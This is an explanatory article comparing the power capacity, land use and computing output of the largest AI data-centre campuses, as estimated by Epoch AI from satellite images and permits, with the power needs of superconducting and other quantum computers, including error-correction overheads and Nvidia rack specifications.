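# The size and power use of frontier AI data centres, compared with quantum computers

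## What an AI data centre and a quantum computer are, and the units for comparing them

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. A quantum computer is a machine that computes with the quantum states of circuits, atoms or light. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre could supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. A superconducting quantum computer fits in a room, and *Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect* (Niu, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its refrigerator draws 10 to 25 kilowatts (kW).

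Dividing the data centre's megawatts by the quantum computer's kilowatts gives a ratio of forty thousand or more, but this compares the maximum power the data centre's chips can draw with the constant draw of the quantum computer's cooling plant. The two machines also do different work.

### From the substation to the chip, and out as heat

Epoch AI treats a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they run chips specialised for AI, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and are close together, generally less than 10 km apart. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. The *campus* is the whole site, including computing buildings, cooling equipment, substations and cleared land.

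Electricity enters through a substation, usually from the grid and sometimes from gas turbines on the site. The chip maker NVIDIA describes the usual route from the substation to the chips in *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*. Transformers lower the voltage from about 35,000 volts to about 415 volts of alternating current. An uninterruptible power supply smooths the current, and metal conductors called busways carry it to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current at 54 volts, and smaller converters beside the chips lower the voltage again. Each conversion loses some energy as heat, and end-to-end efficiency can fall below 90%. Diesel generators next to the buildings provide backup power if the main supply fails.

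NVIDIA wants to shorten this route by converting once, for the whole facility, to 800 volts of direct current, because racks are being designed to use more power. Fast connections between GPUs run over short copper cables, so designers must pack chips closer together to make a larger group work as one. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production* lists the planned generations of rack at 145 kW, 330 kW and 570 kW, with up to 1 MW to follow. A 1 MW rack would need a current of more than 18,000 amperes at 54 volts, compared with 1,250 amperes at 800 volts.

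Almost all the electricity that reaches a chip turns into heat. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends liquid cooling for racks of 50 to 100 kW and above, according to TechInformed's *AI demand turns data center capacity into a performance problem*. In direct-to-chip cooling, liquid picks up the heat at the chip. Chillers or cooling towers, large units with fans around the building or on its roof, then release the heat to the outside air.

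The *IT power* of an AI data centre is the electrical capacity that its computing hardware needs, including storage and network equipment. *Facility power* adds cooling and electrical losses. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1.2 means the site needs 0.2 watts for cooling and losses for every watt of IT power.

IT power is well above the power of the chips alone. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server (processors, memory, networking), then by 1.14 to cover IT equipment outside the servers. A chip that draws 1,000 watts therefore accounts for about 1,740 watts of IT power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the companies with the largest fleets, such as Google and Amazon, which brings facility power to about 2,090 watts. It assumes a PUE of 1.4 for other operators, which brings facility power to about 2,440 watts.

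### The parts of a quantum computer

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a *superposition*, a combination of both, until a measurement turns it into one or the other. The *quantum processing unit* (QPU) is the chip, or the array of atoms, ions or photons, that holds the qubits and manipulates them. Engineers are developing qubits based on superconducting circuits, silicon spins, trapped ions, neutral atoms and photons. Small disturbances from the surroundings destroy the quantum state in all of these types, so most of the machine is equipment that protects or controls the QPU.

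Superconducting qubits are protected by keeping them extremely cold. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (Kawabata, 2026) describes the standard arrangement. The QPU sits at the bottom of a dilution refrigerator at 10 to 20 millikelvin, one to two hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. Several coaxial cables per qubit run up through warmer stages to racks of waveform generators, microwave sources and digitisers at room temperature. One common refrigerator can remove 2 watts of heat at its 4-kelvin stage but only 30 microwatts at its coldest stage, and that limit covers both the heat from the QPU and the heat that leaks in along the cables. The control electronics are therefore kept outside the refrigerator, and adding cables alone cannot bring the machine to a million qubits.

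Among other qubit types, trapped ions need ultra-high-vacuum chambers and stabilised lasers, neutral atoms need powerful lasers, and photonic machines need single-photon sources and detectors, as well as some cooling. Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need?* (2026) cites a preprint that attributes about 80% of a present-day superconducting machine's power use to cooling. Raja Yehia, who co-wrote the preprint, expects that control electronics may use the most power once machines have thousands or millions of qubits.

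The remaining part is ordinary, or classical, computing hardware, which compiles the program, collects the results and, in machines that correct their own errors, works out which errors have occurred.

### Physical and logical qubits

A *physical qubit* is one hardware element, such as a circuit or an atom, and it is unreliable. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) gives typical error rates of 0.1% to 1% per operation or per round of checking. Useful programs are far too long to run reliably at those rates. By one estimate, breaking a 2048-bit RSA encryption key takes about 3.7 billion elementary logic operations, each of which consists of several steps.

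Classical engineers guard against errors by keeping copies, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. The remedy is to spread the state of one *logical qubit* over many physical qubits and to check them indirectly. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack*, break a round of error correction into five steps:

1. The control system entangles helper qubits, called ancillas, with the data qubits, so that their states become linked.
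2. It measures only the ancillas. The results show whether groups of data qubits are consistent with one another, without revealing the stored value. Together they form the *syndrome*.
3. The syndrome travels to a classical computer, the *decoder*.
4. The decoder infers the most likely error.
5. The control system applies the correction, or records it and takes it into account later.

The rounds repeat for as long as the computation lasts. *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), a paper on running decoders on GPUs, reports that a new syndrome arrives about every microsecond from superconducting qubits and every few milliseconds from trapped ions and neutral atoms. If the decoder is slower than this, a backlog builds up. Chen and colleagues explain that a temporary lag does no harm while corrections only need to be recorded. However, some operations depend on the decoder's answer, and the qubits gather new errors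 while they wait for it.

The number of physical qubits needed for one logical qubit depends on the *code*, which is the scheme for spreading the information, and on the code's *distance* d. A code of distance d can correct any error that affects up to (d − 1)/2 qubits, rounded down. The most studied code, the surface code, needs about 2d² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit, or 97 at distance 7. An experiment that Turyshev (2026) analyses in *Quantum Technologies* used 101, including four extra qubits to deal with a particular kind of fault. Its one logical qubit still failed about once in 700 rounds of error correction.

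Greater distance helps only if the physical error rate p lies below a threshold p_th, which is about 1% for the surface code. The logical error rate then scales roughly as

(p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2).

At a physical error rate p of 0.1%, each increase of two in the code distance d divides the logical error rate by ten, while the number of qubits grows with the square of d. Niu and colleagues conclude that reaching one error in 10¹² operations requires a distance of about 25, or roughly a thousand physical qubits per logical qubit. More physical qubits also require more refrigerators. Kawabata takes a published design for breaking RSA-2048 with 1,409 logical and 897,864 physical qubits and assumes, for illustration, that one refrigerator holds 10,000 physical qubits, so the machine would need about 90 refrigerators.

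Other codes need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) reports an experiment with another scheme, in which one logical qubit of distance 7 took 73 physical qubits. *Quantum error correction at ultra-low overhead* (Lu, Li and Deng, 2026) compares 721 physical qubits per logical qubit for the surface code at distance 19 with 48 for a newer family of codes and about 3 for its own code, which relies on moving neutral atoms during each round. The figure of about 3 comes from simulations of a memory, which only has to preserve its contents. A complete set of logical operations and a fast enough decoder remain open problems for the new code. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a review, attributes a ratio of about 2 to 1 to the company QuEra, but that ratio is also for a memory. The surface-code formula leaves out the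 qubits that move information and prepare the special states that some logical operations consume. An *error-corrected quantum computer*, one that computes on logical qubits, does not yet exist at a useful scale.

### Power, energy and actual use

Power is the rate of energy use, so energy is power multiplied by time. A machine that draws 1 MW for one hour uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh), and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh. Published sizes of data centres are nearly always capacities in megawatts, and actual draw is lower. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, even a data centre's peak demand typically stays well below its stated maximum.

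The gap depends on the work. Training clusters often run close to their maximum for long periods, according to Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026), while the load from answering users' requests is more like that of conventional computing. Power use during training still varies from moment to moment, because thousands of GPUs calculate together and then exchange data together. NVIDIA describes racks that swing between about 30% and 100% of full power within milliseconds. Over longer periods, Uptime Institute expects giant data centres to use between 50% and 80% of their power capacity, according to *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

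Take a campus with 1,000 MW of IT power, a PUE of 1.2 and a utilisation of 80%:

- Facility power: 1,000 MW × 1.2 = 1,200 MW.
- Average draw: 1,200 MW × 0.8 = 960 MW.
- Energy in a year: 960 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.4 million MWh, or 8.4 TWh.

At 50% utilisation the same campus would use about 5.3 TWh, so an error about utilisation can matter more than an error about PUE. The 1.2 here is a *peak* PUE, a ratio of capacities, whereas operators usually publish an annual average based on energy use. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry-wide average of 1.52. Many older buildings keep that average high, while new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower.

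*Energetics of Rydberg-atom Quantum Computing* (2026) discusses earlier measurements in which one quantum processor's power draw barely changed between idling and running, because refrigeration and supporting electronics used most of the power. A refrigerator that draws a constant 25 kW uses 219 MWh a year, regardless of how many problems the quantum processor solves.

### Fixing the boundary and the output

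Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues that a performance claim means little until its author has specified the task, the system boundary, the unit of account and the competing machine. The choice of boundary alone can greatly change the result. For an AI chip, counting the whole facility instead of just the chip slightly more than doubles the power. For a superconducting QPU, the power rises from at most about 30 microwatts at the coldest stage to 10 kW or more at the wall socket, a factor of several hundred million. Comparing a bare QPU with an AI campus therefore leaves out almost all of the quantum computer's power use.

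*Unveiling Energetic Advantage in Superconducting Cat-Qubits Quantum Computation* (2026) shows how to avoid this. The study first counts only the signals that stabilise and drive the qubits, then calculates a "billed energy" that includes refrigeration and control electronics. *Power density*, or power per unit of area, also depends on what is counted, because a rack concentrates its power on a small patch of floor while a campus includes roads and cleared land. The fairest comparison for a complete quantum computer is a set of AI racks with their share of the cooling. The quantum computer's total must then include its decoders. In hardware that Niu and colleagues designed, decoding one logical qubit at distance 32 takes between 2.5 and 30 watts, depending on the method. For a thousand logical qubits, simple multiplication gives 2.5 to 30 kW, about as much as a quantum computer's refrigerator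 uses.

Output is harder to compare. AI hardware has a common measure, the *H100-equivalent*, which is a quantity of chips with the same computing speed as one Nvidia H100. It is based on the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, which is also the usual unit for the computation used to train a model. To calculate H100-equivalents, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses a short number format common in training, and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the speed of an H100.

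A qubit count does not belong in that formula because it measures the size of a register, not a speed. It does not show how fast the machine operates, how often it errs or how many logical qubits it can form. One apparatus that Turyshev describes held more than 6,100 atoms, but its builders used it to demonstrate storage and imaging, not logical computation. Counting quantum states does not help either. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, but each run of a program returns one string of n bits, and estimating one quantity typically takes between a thousand and a hundred thousand runs.

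The number of GPUs that matches a quantum processor depends on the problem and on the best classical method at the time, as two experiments in Turyshev's review show. In the first, a 53-qubit processor drew a million samples from a random quantum circuit in about 200 seconds. The original estimate was that the Summit supercomputer would need about 10,000 years, but a later method did it in 15 hours on 512 GPUs, at a fidelity of about 0.4%. If speed scaled in proportion to the number of GPUs, that method would need about 138,000 of them to match the processor. In the second, a 127-qubit processor simulated a grid of interacting magnets. Improved classical methods later reproduced the reported quantities much faster than the experiment, in many cases on ordinary processors or one consumer GPU. The larger processor was therefore equivalent to less than one GPU on that task, although other 127-qubit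 circuits may be far harder to simulate classically.

Comparing machines by the energy they use per solved problem avoids the conversion. Physics Today reports that a working group of the engineering association IEEE is drafting a standard for measuring the energy needed to solve a given problem to a given accuracy, whatever the type of qubit.

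## Satellite images and permits: the land and power of AI campuses

Operators rarely publish the power capacity of an AI campus, and the figures they announce often describe a finished site that is years away. Outsiders can use satellite images to estimate what has been built so far, because most large campuses keep their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations outdoors. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had surveyed 99 sites using such images, permits and company documents.

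### Finding a site and dating its construction

The search described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* usually starts with company announcements, local news, social media posts and other databases. These often name only a town or county, so researchers then search satellite images of the area by eye. After press reports of Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there, with buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

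From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI's researchers look for a combination of features that warehouses lack: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of rectangular diesel generators along its sides, and a substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible.

Epoch AI dates construction by comparing satellite images taken over time. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places frequently, and their free images show when land clearing starts and when roofs go on, at about 10 metres per pixel. Counting cooling fans requires images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which Epoch AI buys from vendors such as Airbus and Vantor. It has only five high-resolution images for each of the three largest sites.

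The date when a finished building starts operating is the hardest to establish, because the chips are indoors. Epoch AI looks for neatly parked cars in place of trucks and cranes, water vapour above cooling towers, and coloured smears on the fans. The smears show that the fans are spinning, because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Drone footage or thermal images sometimes help.

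A building that looks complete in a satellite image may not be operating yet. Epoch AI's entry *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers a Texas campus that OpenAI uses, where Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from March 2026. A month later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 megawatts (MW) was operational, which matched Buildings 1 and 2 alone. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. Where it has neither an image nor a statement, it estimates the date from how long earlier buildings took.

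### From fans and chips to megawatts

Operators size the cooling plant to the heat from the computing hardware, so the plant indicates how much power that hardware can draw. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans or the floor space of each unit. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into a cooling capacity per unit. The IT power is then:

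IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead exists because the plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Satellite images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

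The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers.

Epoch AI prefers to calculate IT power from the number of chips when it knows that number. *Colossus 2*, its entry on the Memphis campus of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, uses both chip counts and cooling equipment. An image from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX's S-1 filing, the disclosure a company makes before it sells shares to the public, later described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took this to mean server power and added its usual 14% for other IT equipment, for a total of 239 MW of IT power.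 For June 2026, the filing implied at least 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW, and the gas turbines that supply the site suggested about 900 MW. The highest of these three estimates is only 11% above the lowest.

More often, Epoch AI has an estimate of a data centre's power but does not know which chips it uses. It infers the chips from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips enter service about three months after their sale. The resulting estimate of computing capacity includes any error in the power estimate as well as any error about the chips.

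Permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough generators to carry the site's peak load, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. A permit is good evidence of what a company intended when it applied, but an image of installed chillers is better evidence of what the site can run now.

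Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, the same as the IT power the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier. Dividing 147 by 103 gives a peak PUE of about 1.4, which Epoch AI usually assumes for such an operator.

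### Error and coverage

According to Epoch AI, about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, the true figure is therefore probably between about 710 and 1,400 MW.

Product specifications suggest that the cooling model alone could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because a cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the model was almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere its results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the reference data, so these results partly reflect its fit to known sites rather than its accuracy on new ones.

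*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, provides an outside check, although its author had earlier worked on Epoch AI's survey. For Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Epoch AI's cooling calculations gave a wide range of 200 to 500 MW, which included the 300 MW supply reported by the local utility.

The cooling model does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard building, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, cools with outside air and has no obvious external fans. One of the two largest sites in the survey uses this design: the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead estimates the campus's power from chips, filings and press reports. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about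 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. This was consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 398 MW for the first seven buildings, or 57 MW each. Epoch AI used the same figure per building for nine more.

The survey began in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). In September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for early December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales.

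Epoch AI's survey prioritises large sites that opened in 2024 or later. The threshold is roughly 100 MW of IT power at completion, or less outside the United States, and planned sites qualify only once construction has begun. The survey therefore omits many smaller data centres, which together could hold a lot of computing capacity, so it is a better guide to the largest campuses than to the world total.

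### The largest sites in November 2026

In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power, ahead of New Carlisle with 910 MW. On 6 November it ranked New Carlisle first with about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2, still at 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. By 30 November Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put Colossus 2 ahead again.

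These changes at the top are weak evidence of which campus is larger. New Carlisle's lead in early November was 91 MW, but 127 MW of its total came from two buildings that nobody had confirmed were running. The latest high-resolution image, from June, showed that the generators and cooling equipment around them were still under construction. Epoch AI assumed the buildings had opened by mid-October, based on how long earlier ones took. The margin of error on each site is also several times the lead.

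The table gives the estimates as of the end of November, except for Fairwater Wisconsin, whose current figures date from July and come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The planned figures come from the ranking of 6 November. The fourth column is calculated by division.

| Site and chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW | Planned IT power (MW) |
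|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 1,531 (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | 824 (reached) |
| Prometheus, Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 | not listed |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 | not listed |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, Microsoft | 369 | 446,000 | 1,210 | 2,263 (2028) |

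Fairwater Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity of any site in the survey, but in July it had reached only a sixth of that capacity. Two sites outside the table also have large capacities planned for 2028: OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico (1,750 MW) and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (1,632 MW).

The site with the most power doesn't always have the most computing capacity, because some chips do more arithmetic per watt than others. For most of November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by power and Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. New Carlisle had 10% more power than Colossus 2 but 26% less computing capacity. Its Amazon Trainium2 chips provided about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the Nvidia B200 and B300 chips at Colossus 2 provided about 1,180. Abilene, which also uses Nvidia chips, overtook New Carlisle in computing capacity with a fifth less power.

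The gap may narrow. Epoch AI expects Amazon to fill the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle with Trainium3 chips, and its projections imply about 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt for those buildings. They imply about 2,000 for the Fairwater Wisconsin site once it is complete, but that figure depends on chips Microsoft has not yet installed.

The ranking also depends on how a site is defined. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a competing list by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, take the top two places. Each cluster spans several campuses and handles ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. SemiAnalysis puts the Columbus cluster above 1 GW, of which about 500 MW is for AI. Under Epoch AI's narrower definition of a site, the same equipment ranks lower.

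### Land and power density

Epoch AI has measured the land area of three campuses. Its researchers traced the edge of the cleared ground on Sentinel-2 images and used software to calculate the area inside. They included substations next to the site but left out power plants further away. The results agree with public documents. For Abilene, a real-estate news company reported 875 acres, or 3.5 square kilometres, the same as the measurement. For Hyperion, a construction company gave dimensions of five miles by one mile, or about 13 square kilometres. The measured area is slightly smaller, at 11 square kilometres, because part of the western edge does not belong to the campus.

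| Campus | Whole site (km²) | Main buildings (km²) | Power | MW per km² of site | MW per km² of buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 300 MW, grid supply | 770 | 4,300 |
| Stargate Abilene | 3.5 | 0.36 | 824 MW, IT power | 235 | 2,290 |
| Stargate Abilene | 3.5 | 0.36 | 1,176 MW, facility power | 336 | 3,270 |
| Hyperion | 11.0 | not known | 1,632 MW, planned IT power | 148, when complete | not known |

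Abilene appears twice because only its facility power is comparable with the figure for Colossus 1, which is the electricity that the utility supplies to the whole site. On that basis, Colossus 1 has more than twice as much power per square kilometre as Abilene. Its true density may be higher still, since the utility's figure excludes the gas turbines on the site. Much of the difference comes from the land between and around the buildings. The main building at Colossus 1 covers almost a fifth of the site, while the eight main buildings at Abilene cover a tenth of a campus that also includes a gas power plant, substations and open ground.

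The two sites are much closer in power density when measured by building footprint. Abilene has about 2.3 kilowatts of IT power per square metre of footprint. This figure is more useful than the density of the whole campus for a comparison with a quantum computer in a room.

Abilene is the easiest campus to calculate, because Epoch AI now counts all eight planned buildings as operating. On a campus that is still growing, power and land can easily come from different stages of construction. Fairwater Wisconsin shows how much this matters. Its first phase covered 315 acres, or 1.27 square kilometres, according to Baxtel, a directory of data centres, and Microsoft later won approval to expand by 1,000 acres. Three divisions are possible:

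- Current power over the first phase: 369 MW ÷ 1.27 km² ≈ 290 MW per km².
- Current power over the first phase and the expansion: 369 MW ÷ 5.32 km² ≈ 69 MW per km².
- Planned power over the first phase: 2,263 MW ÷ 1.27 km² ≈ 1,780 MW per km².

For the same campus, the highest estimate of power per square kilometre is 25 times the lowest. Only the estimate of 290 MW per square kilometre divides operating power by the land used for it, and it assumes that the equipment drawing 369 MW occupies all the land in the first phase.

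New Carlisle has the same problem to a lesser degree. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) gives its area as 1,200 acres, or 4.9 square kilometres. Dividing current IT power by that area gives about 210 MW per square kilometre, but the area includes land for 14 buildings that do not yet operate.

### Announced and operating capacity

In August 2026 the Chinese energy company Envision announced that its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, had entered operation. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million GPUs on 120,000 square metres. On 1 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* listed the campus as newly operational with 118 MW, 6% of the announced capacity. The announced figures describe the completed campus and are consistent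 with each other, since 2 GW spread over a million GPUs is 2 kilowatts each, a plausible amount for a modern AI chip with its server and cooling. At 118 MW, a million GPUs would get only 118 watts each, far too little to run them.

Announced land is even weaker evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented Hyperion in July 2025 as almost the size of Manhattan. Manhattan covers about 59 square kilometres, more than five times the area that Epoch AI measured. Land also costs little compared with what is built on it. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, utility works and land. A company can therefore hold a very large site for years before spending most of the money needed to build a data centre there.

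Developers' announcements of construction milestones also need checking. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its developer, Khazna. In October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground and would finish within 15 months, and the images confirmed that work had begun. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from the same month showed that the foundations were unfinished. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the steelwork was nearing completion only in August. By then, the company had moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026.

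Even forecasts based on permits and visible construction tend to be too early. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected four campuses then under construction to reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026: New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Its later estimates of IT power, multiplied by its usual values for peak PUE, put New Carlisle above 1 GW in March, Colossus 2 in June and Abilene in November. Prometheus was still below 1 GW at the end of November. The delays ranged from two months to more than six.

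Fairwater Wisconsin has slipped as well. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027, but warned that this estimate was more speculative than most. Epoch AI now projects 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Companies can also abandon part of a plan after building has started. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

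Some sites can't be ranked because the claims about them are too incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW site and switched on part of it. The site would be among the largest in the world if all of it were running, but its current rank depends on how much Z.ai has switched on.

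### Huawei's Horinger campus

Most sites in the survey are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Chinese sites are harder to survey. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which may be the company's largest in China. Epoch concluded that the campus had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the campus building by building. Huawei began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. The north zone lacks the heavy cooling typical of AI hardware, so Epoch AI leaves it out. In June 2025, coloured smears on the cooling fans showed that Building 1 was running. In March 2026, there was vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. Epoch AI counted Building 4 from May, when its fans were turning and cars stood outside. Building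 5 followed in August and brought the campus to 170 MW of IT power. For Building 2, Epoch AI relied on a local government notice that the builders had filed for completion in September. It added three months to install servers and projected a total of 216 MW by late December.

Press accounts of the study give a higher figure. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports 286 MW for the four buildings with heavy cooling, three of which are operating. Epoch AI gets a lower figure because it multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the wider Horinger zone. This gives about 217 MW for the four buildings, in line with the projection for December.

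Epoch AI checked its result against the capacity of the campus substation and backup generators. With 216 MW of IT power and a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the four buildings would need 259 to 302 MW, just within the substation's capacity of 304 MW. The generators can supply only 230 MW, but backup capacity at large sites is often below the peak load. The check makes a much larger campus unlikely, but it is less useful for detecting an overestimate, since a company may build a substation with spare capacity.

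Computing capacity is harder to verify. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. It inferred these numbers from Huawei's chip sales and the usual delay before installation. By this estimate, Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly 40% of the figure for Colossus 2, so the two campuses differ more in computing capacity than in power.

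ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports an official figure of 146,000 petaflops for the AI computing capacity of the Horinger zone, which has 62 data centre projects at various stages. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. If both figures use the same number format, the campus would exceed the total for its whole zone. If the official figure counts 16-bit operations, which AI chips typically perform at half the speed, Huawei's share would be about 80,000 petaflops, or a little over half. ABC Color does not give the format, so the comparison does not show whether Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

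The computing specialists Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data centre, their type or the power they use. The checks at Omaha, Abilene and Colossus 2 suggest that they were too pessimistic about power capacity. Their doubts about chips were better founded. When Epoch AI published the Horinger study, it also revised its estimates for Huawei's sister campus at Wuhu. Estimated IT power fell only from 199 to 197 MW, but estimated computing capacity fell by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had first assumed that all the chips were Ascend 910Cs, but now assumed a mixture of four types, including an Nvidia model.

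## Specifications and measurements: AI server racks beside installed quantum computers

The makers of AI racks publish each rack's chip count and power needs, which satellite images can't show. A rack is also much closer in size to a quantum computer than a campus is. A current Nvidia rack draws about 120 to 230 kilowatts (kW). A 20-qubit quantum computer installed near Munich draws at most 30 kW but takes up about eight times as much floor space.

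### What an Nvidia rack contains

Nvidia's NVL72 racks each hold 72 GPUs, with connections fast enough for them to work as one large processor. Lenovo's product guide for its version, the GB300 NVL72, lists 18 computing trays, each 4.4 centimetres high and holding four GPUs and two ordinary processors. Nine switch trays connect the GPUs to one another through copper wiring at the back. Six or eight 33 kW power shelves feed a vertical metal bar, which carries direct current at about 50 volts to the trays.

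The rack has a thermal design power of 135 kW, the steady load that engineers design its cooling to handle. Its power use can peak at 155 kW. At 135 kW, each GPU accounts for about 1,900 watts, including its share of the processors, switches and fans. Six power shelves can supply 198 kW, enough for the peak. The version with eight shelves has spare capacity in case one fails.

Liquid flowing through metal plates on the GPUs, processors and switch chips removes about 90% of the heat. Fans remove the other 10%, or 13.5 kW per rack, from parts such as drives and network modules. NVIDIA gives 120 kW for a full rack of the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, and says air alone can't cool it because the air would have to be below freezing or move at close to gale speed. Liquid is nearly 1,000 times as dense as air, so a much smaller flow can carry the same heat.

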